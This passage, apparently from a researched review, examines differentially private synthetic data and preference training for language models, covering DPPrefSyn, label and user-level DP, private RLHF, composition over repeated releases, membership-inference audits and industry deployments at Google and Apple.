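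With noise added for privacy, learning a weight for each of 1,024 numbers would take too much data, so the program first reduces each difference to 20 numbers. It does this with a private version of principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data varies most. It then sorts the differences into five clusters with a private version of k-means. Gao and Yang reason that people with similar tastes will produce differences that point in similar directions. The program then trains one linear reward model for each cluster with DP-SGD.

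The synthetic data starts from public prompts, such as the 52,000 instructions in the Alpaca collection. For each prompt, a language model (by default LLaMA-7B-chat) writes five responses. The program picks a cluster at random, with larger clusters more likely, and scores the five responses with that cluster's reward model. The highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring response becomes the rejected one. If their scores differ by less than 0.5, the program discards the pair. It would keep A and B from the table above with either set of weights, but the preferred and rejected labels would be swapped.

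When the total ε is 2, the PCA and the clustering use 0.25 each, leaving 1.5 for the reward models. Each of the five models can use the full 1.5 without raising the total, because every comparison belongs to only one cluster.

Gao and Yang use public prompts to save privacy budget, and argue that a person's preferences stay the same whatever the prompt. This is plausible for preferences like short answers or a friendly tone, but less plausible for those that depend on the subject, such as wanting terse answers about code and full ones about medicine.

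Very little of the private data gets into the synthetic set. The learned preferences are five lists of 20 weights, which is probably why the method tolerates noise well. Those weights can represent a general preference for detail, but probably not a preference for one product's vocabulary over another's.

The most direct check on whether the weights capture people's choices used Anthropic-HH, a set of comparisons by annotators who looked for helpful and harmless answers. A linear reward model picked the annotators' favourite in 66 per cent of test pairs, compared with 62 per cent for a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 and 50 per cent for guessing. Gao and Yang do not give the privacy setting for this test.

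### Win rates and attacks

Gao and Yang tested the synthetic comparisons by training an assistant on them in two stages. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach Pythia-2.8B, a small public language model, to imitate the preferred responses. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. As a baseline, they trained directly on the real data with DP, using half of the data for each stage.

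The table gives win rates at ε = 2. GPT-4o judged each assistant's answer against the response people had preferred in the test data. OpenAssistant contains assistant-style conversations, and TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts.

| Test | No training, % | Direct DP, fine-tuning only, % | Direct DP, after DPO, % | DPPrefSyn, fine-tuning only, % | DPPrefSyn, after DPO, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
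| OpenAssistant | 2.11 | 4.38 | 6.18 | 9.10 | 11.04 |
| Anthropic-HH | 12.14 | 31.53 | 37.02 | 55.21 | 56.48 |
| TL;DR | 11.64 | 22.57 | 62.02 | 62.49 | 68.54 |

DPPrefSyn scored highest on all three datasets, beating non-private training on the real preference data, which scored 8.20 on OpenAssistant, 38.72 on Anthropic-HH and 64.52 on TL;DR. Synthetic data cannot contain more information about the annotators' preferences than the data it came from, so something else must have raised the scores.

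DPPrefSyn also protected better against a membership inference attack on the OpenAssistant models. The attack's score is the probability, in per cent, that it ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training set, so guessing scores 50. At ε = 4, the attack scored between 62 and 70 on three directly trained models and about 51 on the DPPrefSyn models. Gao and Yang report using 1,000 held-out test records but list only 712 in the English test set, so the exact figures need some caution.

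The attack scored about 50 or 51 on DPPrefSyn's models even when the method added no privacy noise. The attack failed because these models never trained on private text, so the result does not show what differential privacy contributed.

### Where the improvement comes from

Most of DPPrefSyn's advantage appears during supervised fine-tuning, when the assistant imitates text written by LLaMA-7B-chat. On TL;DR, DPPrefSyn led by 40 points after fine-tuning but by only 6.5 after DPO. On Anthropic-HH, its lead shrank from 24 points to 19. DPO, which uses both the preferred and the rejected responses, helped the directly trained assistant more on both datasets. Fine-tuning uses the private preferences a little, since they determine which of the five responses the assistant imitates, but Gao and Yang attribute the large gain at this stage mainly to the quality of the generator's responses.

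Changing the model that writes the responses can reverse the result. The table gives win rates on OpenAssistant at ε = 4 for three newer models that Gao and Yang trained as assistants. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-3-4B and Llama-3-8B to write the responses.

| Model trained | No training, % | Direct DP training, % | DPPrefSyn, responses by Qwen, % | DPPrefSyn, responses by Llama, % |
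|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 48.17 | 54.92 | 86.52 | 51.69 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.30 | 30.06 | 36.24 | 36.01 |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.15 | 45.79 | 60.25 | 42.28 |

With Llama's responses, DPPrefSyn did worse than direct DP training on two of the three models. Changing which model wrote the responses changed the Qwen assistant's win rate by 35 points, even though the private comparisons were the same in both columns.

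Gao and Yang ran two controls on OpenAssistant with Pythia, also at ε = 4. In the first, they replaced DPPrefSyn's Alpaca prompts with OpenAssistant's own, and its score fell from 11.85 to 10.39. In the second, they gave direct DP training new responses from LLaMA-7B-chat, ranked by a trained reward model, and its score rose from 6.12 to 9.52. Better responses closed about three fifths of the original gap between direct DP training and DPPrefSyn.

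They conclude that neither better prompts nor a better generator fully explains the lead. Each control supports this on its own, but the two factors may together produce the lead. If the improved direct training used OpenAssistant's prompts, as seems likely, the comparable score for DPPrefSyn is 10.39. That leaves a lead of 0.87 points, which is smaller than the standard error of each win rate (about 1.1 points with 712 test prompts).

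The private preferences probably still contribute something. DPPrefSyn's win rate on TL;DR rose from 67.50 at ε = 0.5 to 72.20 without noise, and on OpenAssistant it rose from 9.86 to 12.36. If the reward models' choices made no difference, reducing the noise in them should not help. The method also seems to handle noise better than direct training in some cases. With Llama-3-8B as the assistant and Qwen writing the responses, DPPrefSyn lost 1.3 points when trained at ε = 4 instead of without noise, while direct training lost 13.3.

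The experiments lack a control in which the same generator answers the same prompts but the program picks the preferred response at random or with a public reward model. The "no training" column is not such a control, because that assistant was not trained on the generator's responses. A more direct test would train a reward model on the synthetic pairs and measure how often it predicts people's choices in private data withheld from the program.

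### Tastes that few people share

Gao and Yang designed the clusters to preserve differences between people, and found that three or more clusters worked better than one. To test whether clusters correspond to real tastes, they had GPT-4 answer each prompt once for a schoolchild and once for a doctoral student, and simulated readers who preferred one or the other. The clustering separated the groups almost perfectly, with one making up 95.6 per cent of its cluster and the other 93.1 per cent. This was an easy test, because the two groups wanted opposite things and the clustering ran without privacy noise.

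The clusters also group comparisons rather than people, so one person's choices can end up in several clusters. A cluster may reflect a type of question as much as a type of user.

The program drops any cluster with less than 1/(*K* + 4) of the data, where *K* is the number of clusters, because training a reward model with DP-SGD on fewer comparisons would weaken privacy. With five clusters, the minimum is one ninth. On Anthropic-HH, the program could therefore drop a group of almost 17,900 comparisons with a distinct pattern, which is far larger than the groups the privacy guarantee requires it to exclude. A smaller group might instead share a cluster with a larger one, whose tastes would then dominate the weights.

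Even when a preference gets its own cluster, the users who hold it may not benefit. The synthetic records do not identify which cluster's reward model ranked them, so the assistant trains on conflicting examples with no indication of which kind of user each one suits. If 60 per cent of the records favour detailed answers and 40 per cent favour plain ones, the assistant will tend to give everyone detailed answers. A company could add the cluster's number to each record and let users choose a style, though Gao and Yang do not test this.

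The privacy accounting also has a gap. The program counts the comparisons in each cluster exactly and uses those counts to decide how often to pick each reward model. Gao and Yang call this a DP histogram, but their algorithm adds no noise to it, and their privacy proof covers only the PCA, the clustering and the reward models. The leak is probably tiny, because one comparison among 14,167 hardly changes a cluster's share, but the stated ε does not cover it. Adding noise would fix this with little effect on the counts. The smallest cluster allowed on OpenAssistant has about 1,574 comparisons, so noise with a standard deviation of 10, which Yu and colleagues added to their topic counts, would typically change its size by less than 1 per cent.

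### Protecting only the choice

Another group of methods uses label differential privacy, which protects a person's choice between two responses but not the prompt or the responses. Here, two datasets are neighbours if they differ only in one label, such as whether someone chose A or B.

Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, use randomised response, a survey technique from 1965. Each person's device reports the true choice with probability

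$$\alpha=\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

and the opposite choice otherwise. The probability of a true report is 73 per cent when ε is 1 and 98 per cent when ε is 4. Nobody else sees the true choice, so people do not have to trust the company with it.

The company can correct for the false reports because it knows how common they are. Suppose 700 of 1,000 people prefer A and ε is 1. On average, about 592 will report A. If *q* is the reported share, the estimate of the true share is

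$$\hat p=\frac{q-(1-\alpha)}{2\alpha-1}=\frac{0.592-0.269}{0.462}\approx 0.70 .$$

The estimate will typically be off by about three percentage points. Chowdhury and colleagues build a similar correction into the training of a linear reward model. They prove that with *d* features and *n* comparisons, the additional error is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\sqrt{\frac dn} .$$

Four times as many comparisons halve the error. If people trust the company to collect their true choices and add noise later, the additional error is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, so four times as many cut it to a quarter. These results were tested only on simulated data. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) extends the theory, again with randomised response.

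The method treats prompts as public because annotators usually get them from an existing dataset. This doesn't hold for a company's own log, where the prompt is often more sensitive than the choice. Label privacy would work better with synthetic prompts that are already private, since it could then protect the annotators who judge the answers, but it would still not recover the original users' preferences.

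A choice can also be sensitive in itself. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (Qi, Wang and Wang, 2026) uses answers from the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and gender. It compares randomised response and DP-SGD with the exponential mechanism, which picks an answer at random but is more likely to pick a higher-scoring one. The survey answers are points on a scale, so they are more like star ratings than like choices between two responses.

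### Many choices from the same person

Randomised response works badly when a company wants to protect all of one user's choices together. If a user makes *m* choices, the total privacy budget ε is split among them, leaving only ε/*m* for each. With 50 choices and a total ε of 3, each report has only a 51.5 per cent chance of being true, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, propose AUP-RLHF, which averages the gradients from each user's choices before adding noise. Averages over many choices should be similar from user to user, so less noise is needed to hide one person. They tested it on TL;DR summaries with 1,800 users and 50 choices each. When ε was 8, Gemma-2-2B trained this way won 63 per cent of comparisons with the same model before preference training. When ε was 3,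 the trained model won only 39 per cent, so the preference training had made it worse.

The method reduces noise partly by removing unusual users. In each batch, the program counts how many users have an average gradient close to a given user's. It leaves that user out of the step if fewer than half do and keeps them if at least two thirds do. Between those limits, the chance of being kept rises steadily. In a batch of 90 users, the limits would be 45 and 60, so someone close to 50 others would have a one in three chance of staying. An unusual user may have answered carelessly, but may also belong to a minority that wants different answers. Zhang and colleagues do not measure how well the model serves the users the method leaves out.

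*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports results comparable to ordinary DPO while protecting preferences, but its privacy guarantee covers only individual records. It leaves user-level protection and multi-turn feedback to future work.

### Private reinforcement learning

Wu and colleagues protect prompts, responses and choices together by applying DP-SGD to every stage of training: supervised fine-tuning, the reward model and PPO. The reward model has to be private even though the PPO stage after it is too, because the privacy accounting for PPO assumes that each batch depends on only a small random part of the data. A reward model trained without DP-SGD would have learned from all the comparisons, so every batch would depend on all of them.

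Each of the three stages used a separate part of the data, on the assumption that no user appeared in more than one part. Under that assumption, the stages' privacy losses don't add up, so a single ε covers all three. In a product, the same person often supplies both prompts and ratings, so a company would have to enforce this separation or account for the extra privacy loss.

The table gives average rewards for summaries of Reddit posts, as scored by a reward model trained without privacy.

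| Model | Fine-tuned, ε = 4 | After PPO, ε = 4 | Fine-tuned, no DP | After PPO, no DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 1.53 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 1.76 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.52 | 1.06 | 0.54 | 1.49 |

At ε = 4, learning from preferences raised the largest model's reward by 0.54, compared with 0.95 without privacy. The two smaller models kept a fifth to a quarter of the gain they made without privacy. At ε = 1, all three models had lower rewards after PPO than after fine-tuning.

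Private training reduced performance much less on another task, writing positive film reviews. GPT-2 Large scored 3.20 at ε = 4 and 3.32 without privacy. That task used a public reward model that recognised positive text, so the assistant did not have to learn anyone's preferences from private data. Wu and colleagues suggest that summarising is harder, but learning the reward privately may also explain part of the difference.

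These models are very old and small, so the sizes of their losses are weak evidence of what would happen with current assistants. Private PPO keeps the connection between a real prompt and a real choice, which DPPrefSyn breaks. But the company has to repeat the private training for each new assistant, and annotators still see users' prompts unless users make the choices themselves.

### Learning from ratings, clicks and second attempts

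Gao and Yang believe that DPPrefSyn is the first method to produce private synthetic preference data. All three of its datasets contain annotators' judgments. The method needs two responses to the same prompt, so it could not process an ordinary chatbot log without changes. The public Chatbot Arena conversations would suit it better.

A company could adapt the method to ratings by training a private model to predict a thumbs-up from a single prompt and response, then ranking new responses by that prediction. However, a low rating may mean only that the user asked for something difficult, so the model might learn which subjects make people unhappy instead of which answers they like. Comparing two responses to the same prompt largely removes this problem.

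Another option is to put the satisfaction signal in the generator's training text. Yue and colleagues did something similar with restaurant reviews, and classifiers trained on the synthetic reviews still predicted star ratings well. But a reviewer's opinion is usually clear from the text of the review. A user may give a fluent answer a thumbs-down because of one wrong date, and DP generators are poor at learning such details.

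A generator that writes whole conversations could in principle also reproduce users' second attempts at a request, such as "no, my subscription". Xu and colleagues generated such conversations but did not check whether the simulated users rephrased their requests after a bad answer as often as real users did.

A simpler option is for a chatbot company to count how often users rephrase their requests on each topic, much as Korolova and colleagues counted clicks. If users rephrase a request in 60 of 180 conversations about cancellations, adding noise with a standard deviation of 10 would usually give a count between 50 and 70. That is accurate enough to show that the assistant handles cancellations badly, but the company would still have to find out what those users wanted.

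## What the privacy guarantee covers and what it leaves open

A company gets a mathematical guarantee in exchange for whatever it loses by replacing its log, and people disagree about how much that guarantee is worth. Ponomareva and colleagues write that, with suitable settings and audits, a company can treat DP synthetic data as fully anonymous. There is a strong case for this view, because masking names defends only against the attacks that someone thought of, while DP limits every attack, including future ones that draw on other databases. Critics accept the mathematics but argue that it guarantees less than most users would assume. The proof covers one unit of data, in one dataset, at one value of ε, and a person's privacy may depend on something the proof doesn't cover.

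### What epsilon means to a suspicious observer

Suppose an observer thinks there is a chance *p* that a certain query was in the log. Leaving δ aside, seeing the entire synthetic log can raise that chance to at most

$$\frac{p\,e^{\varepsilon}}{1-p+p\,e^{\varepsilon}} .$$

The odds (the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false) can grow by a factor of at most e^ε.

| Suspicion beforehand | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 6 | ε = 10 |
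|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 3.9% | 69% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 17% | 80% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 73% | 95% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

At ε = 3, a weak suspicion stays fairly weak. At ε = 6, it can become strong, and at ε = 10 the limit has almost no effect.

The table applies to an observer who doesn't know whether a query was in the log at all. Another observer may know that a colleague typed a query on Tuesday, but not whether it was about HIV or hay fever. If the guarantee covers adding or removing one record, replacing one query with another counts as two steps, and the odds can change by a factor of up to e^(2ε). At ε = 3, a 1 per cent suspicion could then rise to 80 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for a single step.

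### Twenty queries from one person

Most experiments on synthetic queries protect one record at a time. Suppose a woman types 20 queries over a month while planning to leave a violent husband, and the company protects each query with an ε of 1 and a δ of one in a million. For all 20 together, the group-privacy bound allows the odds that her queries were in the data to change by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. The δ term grows to 282, and because a δ of 1 or more rules nothing out, the bound guarantees no privacy for the 20 queries as a group.

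Protecting each query separately still has some value. If only one of the 20 queries contains her new address, the limit for a single record applies to the address. But all 20 suggest that she is planning to leave, and this protection is weakest against inferences drawn from many queries together. Reporters identified Thelma Arnold in the AOL data by combining her searches.

The company could make the per-query guarantee much stricter. To give this user an overall ε of 3 and δ of one in a million, it would need an ε of 0.15 and a δ of about 8.5 in a billion for each query under the general formula. Ponomareva and colleagues say that protecting single records has limited meaning in most real applications, and recommend protecting everything a user contributed.

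### Training with the user as the privacy unit

In *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested two ways to protect all of a user's records together. The simpler one keeps at most *k* records from each user, then runs ordinary DP-SGD with enough noise to hide *k* records instead of one. The other, user-wise DP-SGD, draws a batch of users at each step, averages the gradients of a few records from each user, and clips each user's average, so that someone with 5,000 emails has no more influence on a step than someone with one.

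They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on 240,173 emails from the American energy company Enron, counting each sender as a user. Half the senders had written at most two emails, and one had written 5,049. The table shows the simpler method's perplexity on other emails. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones, so lower is better.

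| Emails kept per sender | No DP | ε = 8 | ε = 3 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.0 | 30.1 | 32.0 | 35.7 |
| 5 | 19.9 | 28.7 | 30.9 | 34.3 |
| 10 | 19.5 | 28.5 | 31.5 | 35.2 |

Keeping more emails per sender gives the model more to learn from but requires more noise, so ten worked best at ε = 8 and five at the stricter settings. User-wise DP-SGD gave similar results, with perplexities of 29.9 at ε = 8 and 34.0 at ε = 1 when it used randomly chosen passages. Chua and colleagues also tried a method with the best known theoretical guarantee, which drops users whose gradients differ from the rest, but found that its assumptions could be too restrictive for real data.

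The private models predicted the emails much less well than the non-private ones, but the Enron dataset had only about 18,000 senders. Ponomareva and colleagues put the minimum for DP fine-tuning at tens of thousands of privacy units. A large search company has far more users than that, so protecting whole users should reduce its models' quality less.

Charles, Ganesh and colleagues studied the same two approaches in *Learning with User-Level Differential Privacy Under Fixed Compute Budgets* (2025). They tightened the accounting for the simpler one, which lets a company keep more records per user with little extra noise, and suggested starting with the median number per user. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, clipping by user often does better with the same amount of compute, especially when users differ a lot and ε is small. But it requires changing how data reaches the model, and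 no well-known DP training library offers it. Some new work, including *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026), still protects one prompt at a time.

In practice, user-level protection applies to accounts, so someone with two accounts and an ε of 1 for each has an effective ε of about 2. Group chats and emails are harder to protect because one message can reveal something about several people. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a method that counts each message against everyone who sent or received it, then selects messages so that no one is counted for more than a fixed number of them.

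### What the proof does not cover

In search, the guarantee may not cover the document paired with a query. The pages may well be public, as Carranza and colleagues assumed, but the list of pages can come from users' behaviour. Suppose a company generates a synthetic query for every page that somebody clicked on. If only one person ever opened a page about a rare disease, the page's presence in the synthetic data reveals that click, regardless of the query's wording. Generating queries for every page in the index avoids this leak. In a chatbot log, the document may be a contract the user uploaded, and it needs the same protection as the request.

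The guarantee is weaker for secrets that several people type. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of relatives who each discuss one family member's illness. If five relatives do so and ε is 1 per user, the shared fact is protected only at ε = 5, and a 1 per cent suspicion could rise to 60 per cent. The person who is ill may never have used the service. If 200 employees type the code name of an unannounced product, the guarantee provides no useful protection for the name. Semantic support protection, which Bao and colleagues designed for infrequent texts, does not protect it either.

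DP also allows conclusions about people in general. If a synthetic log shows that people who search for a certain drug usually have epilepsy, an employer can infer that a job applicant who takes the drug probably has epilepsy, whether or not the applicant's searches were in the original log.

The guarantee covers only the log used for fine-tuning. A generator may have memorised someone's phone number from a public web page during pretraining, and could put it in a synthetic query however small ε is. Ponomareva and colleagues list private text in pretraining data as an open problem. The problem would be more serious if a company started from a model it had already trained on raw chats without DP, because those chats could leak through the generator and the stated ε would not account for them.

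Even with a small ε, anyone with access to the storage, including an employee or a hacker, can read the raw log for as long as the company keeps it. Adding the noise on each user's device would remove the need to trust the company. But Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that a company hiding everything each user contributed this way would need about *n*² users to learn as much as a trusted server learns from *n*, or 100 million users instead of 10,000. They find secure hardware more promising, because it can run a publicly inspectable program on the data without letting the server's operator see it.

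### A new release every week

A search engine has to renew its synthetic log regularly to keep up with new topics. Suppose it trains a new generator every week on everything logged since January, each time with an ε of 1 and a δ of one in a million. A query from the first week is in the training data for all 52 releases. Under basic composition, which adds the losses, the total for that query is an ε of 52 and a δ of 52 in a million, which puts no useful limit on what an observer could learn. To keep the year's ε at 3, the company would have to limit each weekly release to an ε of about 0.058.

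Advanced composition is no help here. It gives a total of about 127, because the formula improves on simple addition only when each ε is small. Tighter methods track the privacy losses in more detail, among them Rényi DP, Gaussian DP and privacy loss distributions. For a rough calculation, treat each week's training as a single release with Gaussian noise. An ε of 1 then corresponds to a ratio μ of about 0.237 between the largest effect of one record and the noise, and the year's releases combine to

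$$\mu_{\text{year}}=0.237\times\sqrt{52}\approx 1.71 .$$

At a δ of one in a million, this is an ε of about 9.1. That guarantee is much stronger than an ε of 52, but it still allows a suspicion to rise from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. To keep the yearly total to 3, the company could use an ε of about 0.35 each week, six times as much as basic composition would allow.

The company could instead train each generator only on that week's queries. Each query would then affect only one release, so its ε would stay at 1. But a person who searches every week would still contribute to all 52 releases, so that user's privacy loss would accumulate as before. A single week's log also contains fewer examples of each rare intent.

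### When the program does not match the proof

The stated ε is correct only if the training program does what the proof assumes. Most accounting assumes that each record has an independent random chance of entering each batch, but most software shuffles the data and splits it into fixed-size batches. Ponomareva and colleagues cite research in which this made the true ε up to four times the stated one. If the stated ε is 2, the true one could then be 8, and an attacker who was 1 per cent sure that a record was in the training data could become up to 97 per cent sure, rather than 7 per cent.

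Developers often pack several short texts, such as queries, into one training sequence to save computing time. If the program clips the gradient of the whole sequence, changing one query can shift the result by twice the clipping length, so the privacy accounting has to assume a higher sensitivity than usual. Ponomareva and colleagues advise against packing when using standard DP software.

### Traces in synthetic text

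In an audit, testers attack the finished product to see what leaks. This can expose programming errors that a proof would miss, and it gives an idea of how far actual leakage is below the formal limit.

Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, studied attackers who see only the synthetic text, not the generator. They wrote 1,000 artificial records, or canaries, and added about half of them to a set of film reviews or news articles, repeating each 12 times. They then fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on the result without DP. Guessing would score 50 and a perfect attack 100, as in the attack on DPPrefSyn's models.

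The best attacks using only the synthetic text scored 74 on the film reviews and 68 on the news. Attackers who could query the generator scored at least 91. A canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often for the synthetic text to expose it as much as the generator did. This is a good reason to delete the generator or restrict access to it after use.

The most successful attack compared how often pairs of neighbouring words occurred. In one test, about 30 of a canary's word pairs appeared somewhere in the synthetic reviews when the canary had been in the training data, and 28 when it had not. Long copied passages were very rare, so someone checking the synthetic text for copied sentences would probably find nothing wrong.

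Meeus and colleagues also found that the strangest canaries, such as strings of random words, are easy to detect in the model but have little effect on its output. Canaries with an ordinary beginning and an unusual ending left clearer traces and raised the best scores to 76 and 72. Searching the output for planted numbers, as in the canary test on retrieval queries, may therefore miss much of the information that leaks through synthetic text. These results come from a generator without DP, so they do not measure how well DP works.

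### Whether unusual records leak more

In *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) tested DP generators on real records that appeared only once. Their four datasets contained hospital discharge summaries, patients' posts about drug side effects, financial news and EU legislation, each with 604 to 5,102 records. They generated text by DP fine-tuning, private evolution and *EPSVec*, all with Llama models of about 1 billion parameters. They set ε to 0.5, 1, 2 or 4, and also generated text without DP.

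For each setting, Sun and colleagues produced 100 synthetic collections and added one target record to the private data for about half of them. Their attack calculated 32 measures of resemblance between a record and the synthetic text, such as shared phrases, and they reported whichever measure worked best.

The table gives the results for records with rare labels, using a fine-tuned generator. In the discharge summaries, for example, these are the records of patients with at least eight accompanying illnesses. The figures in brackets show the percentage of records in the private data that the attack correctly identified while wrongly flagging at most 5 per cent of records outside it. Guessing would identify 5 per cent.

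| Records with rare labels | No DP | ε = 4 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts about side effects | 86 (59%) | 59 (13%) | 58 (11%) |
| Discharge summaries | 77 (28%) | 56 (8%) | 58 (3%) |
| EU legislation | 64 (23%) | 57 (9%) | 57 (6%) |

DP removed most of the leakage, including for outliers, which are records whose embeddings were far from the rest. The average score for outliers fell from 80 without DP to 59 with it.

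Sun and colleagues conclude that DP protects unusual records less well than ordinary ones. At ε = 4, the attack on the fine-tuned generator scored 2 to 6 points higher for outliers than for randomly chosen records. Records with rare labels were not consistently more exposed, with differences ranging from 3 points lower to 6 points higher. *EPSVec* did show a clear difference of about 8 points on the EU legislation. A more direct test on the side-effect posts at ε = 4 used the same comparison group for outliers and ordinary records. The attack scored 13 points higher for outliers, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 24.

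Much of the leakage that remained under DP could be due to chance. Each setting had only about 50 target records in the private data, so a measure that could not detect leakage would typically score 4 to 6 points away from 50, and the best of 32 such measures would tend to score higher. On the financial news, the best score rose from 60 at ε = 4 to 65 at ε = 0.5, although stricter privacy should not increase leakage. At ε = 0.5, the attack caught 16 per cent of the target records, but a true ε of 0.5 allows at most 13.6 per cent in a test that swaps one record for another. Either chance raised the figure or the program did not achieve its stated ε.

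The same problem affects the finding that, under DP, a tenth of the records carried about 40 per cent of the leakage. Sun and colleagues compare this with the 10 per cent expected if all records leaked equally. But if the scores for individual records were only normally distributed noise, the top tenth would hold about 44 per cent of the positive total. They call the evidence that DP concentrates leakage suggestive, and acknowledge that their error ranges do not include the variation from repeating the whole experiment.

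They also looked for features, such as length or unusual wording, that would identify vulnerable records in advance, and found no useful ones. A company therefore can't count on making its log safe by deleting the queries that look riskiest. However, the test included so few records that it could have missed a moderate effect.

### Privacy as a claim that someone has to specify

In *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) argue that privacy is a claim about what an attacker can infer, and that data is not private just because it is synthetic. They screened papers from three major conferences in 2024 and 2025. At ICML in 2025, only a small minority of the papers that used synthetic data supported statements about privacy with a formal guarantee or a simulated attack. They also assessed seven commercial tools for generating synthetic data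 and rated one as offering DP with a stated ε.

Zhao and colleagues want anyone who presents synthetic data as private to specify the attacker and inference they considered, state the remaining risks, and give at least one kind of evidence. For example, a company might claim that someone who sees all the synthetic queries it released this year could revise the odds by at most a factor of 20 when judging whether a given account contributed to them. It would also say that this claim does not cover secrets shared between accounts or protect against staff who can read the log.

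The proposed standard accepts a DP guarantee with a stated ε as evidence but sets no upper limit on ε, so a company could meet it with an ε of 100. Zhao and colleagues warn that the small chance of failure that δ allows can fall mostly on rare records.

Ponomareva and colleagues defend larger values of ε on practical grounds. They consider a guarantee at ε = 10 almost vacuous in formal terms, but think it may still give substantial protection because real attackers know much less than the proof assumes. On this view, low measured leakage is evidence of protection even when ε is large. The subgroup audit gives this some support. At ε = 4, the formal limit allows an attack to catch nearly every target record at a 5 per cent false alarm rate, but the best attack on the fine-tuned generator caught 18 per cent.

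Zhao and colleagues reply that such results are informative but provisional, and that people tend to treat them as conclusive. An audit only shows that certain attacks failed. Meeus and colleagues got higher scores just by designing better canaries, and the attack on DPPrefSyn's preference-tuned models failed even without privacy noise. Ponomareva and colleagues themselves cite evidence that two models with the same ε and δ can leak different amounts, depending on settings such as batch size and learning rate. They recommend auditing a model before use and repeating each canary at least as many times as the maximum number of records one user may contribute.

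An audit is more convincing when the synthetic log stays inside the company, because the company can stop using the log if someone discovers a better attack. The company cannot recall copies of a published log, so a small ε matters much more in that case because it also limits future attacks.

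## What companies do in practice, and what replacement costs

Google and Apple use differential privacy to create or select synthetic text for their products, but neither has described replacing a whole search or chatbot log with it. OpenAI and Microsoft say they train on consumers' real conversations unless people opt out. Full replacement takes several times as much computing as ordinary fine-tuning, though a company can spread the cost over every team that uses the result.

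### Products and experiments

Kurakin and Ponomareva describe how Google trained a safety classifier on private synthetic text. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes the use of synthetic text in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. Apple's 2025 post, *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy*, explains how the company selects synthetic emails. The table compares these projects with Yue and colleagues' experiment on Microsoft customers' feedback.

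| Task | Stage | Stated ε | Privacy unit | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, safety classifier for phones | Product | None | Not stated | None |
| Google, proofreading in Gboard | Product | Below 10, for a small scoring model | One user | 2.47 to 7.18% in live use |
| Apple, text generation in email | Beta software | None | Not stated | None |
| Microsoft, sorting customer feedback | Research | 4 | One piece of feedback | None; accuracy fell |

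Google's safety classifier comes closest to the full proposal. It checks the output of an on-phone language model for inappropriate content. Google fine-tuned a DP generator on internal examples of unsafe content, then trained the classifier on the generator's output, which staff could filter and edit. Private synthetic text usually preserves broad distinctions such as safe versus unsafe, so this use is little evidence of whether the method would work for a search engine or an assistant. Without an ε or an accuracy figure, outsiders also can't judge how private or how good the classifier is. Kurakin and Ponomareva mention several other applications at Google but don't name them.

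In Gboard's proofreading feature, users' typing affects only the choice of synthetic text. *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's Gemini model added grammatical mistakes to clean sentences and a simulator added typing slips. This produced about 1.2 million pairs of faulty and correct sentences without using any user's text.

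To find the pairs that most resembled real typing, they scored each correct sentence with two small language models of about 8 million parameters. One had learned only from public text. The other had also learned from users' typing through federated learning, in which phones calculate changes to a model from their own text and send only those changes to a server. Training on the phones' data satisfied DP. Each sentence received the weight

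$$w=0.01+1.99\,\sigma\big(40.64\,S_f-30.44\,S_p-1.59\big),$$

where *S*ₚ and *S*_f are the average log-probabilities that the public and privately tuned models give the sentence's words, and σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the public model gives a sentence −4.0. The weight is about 0.3 if the private model gives it −3.0, and about 1.8 if it gives −2.9. Zhang and colleagues chose the constants inside the brackets by checking which ones best predicted how users had responded to ten earlier models. They then kept the sentences with a weight of at least 1, which were about half.

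In a live test, the resulting model did 2.47 to 7.18 per cent better than the older one on measures such as how often users accepted a correction. The test compared two whole training recipes, so it doesn't show how much the private scores contributed. In offline tests, filtering with those scores raised the share of acceptable first answers from 69.2 to 70.5 per cent on the older test data and slightly lowered it on the synthetic test data. Most of the live improvement may therefore have come from Gemini's sentences. The stated ε covers the small scoring model but not the acceptance rates, although averages over many users probably reveal very little about any one user.

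Google's smaller keyboard models still learn directly from users' typing under DP. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) dates the first formal guarantees to 2022, and Xu and Zhang report that every Gboard production language model trained on user data now has a formal DP guarantee. In May 2025, Zhang and colleagues wrote that developers had not yet used DP synthetic data to train models with billions of parameters for mobile products.

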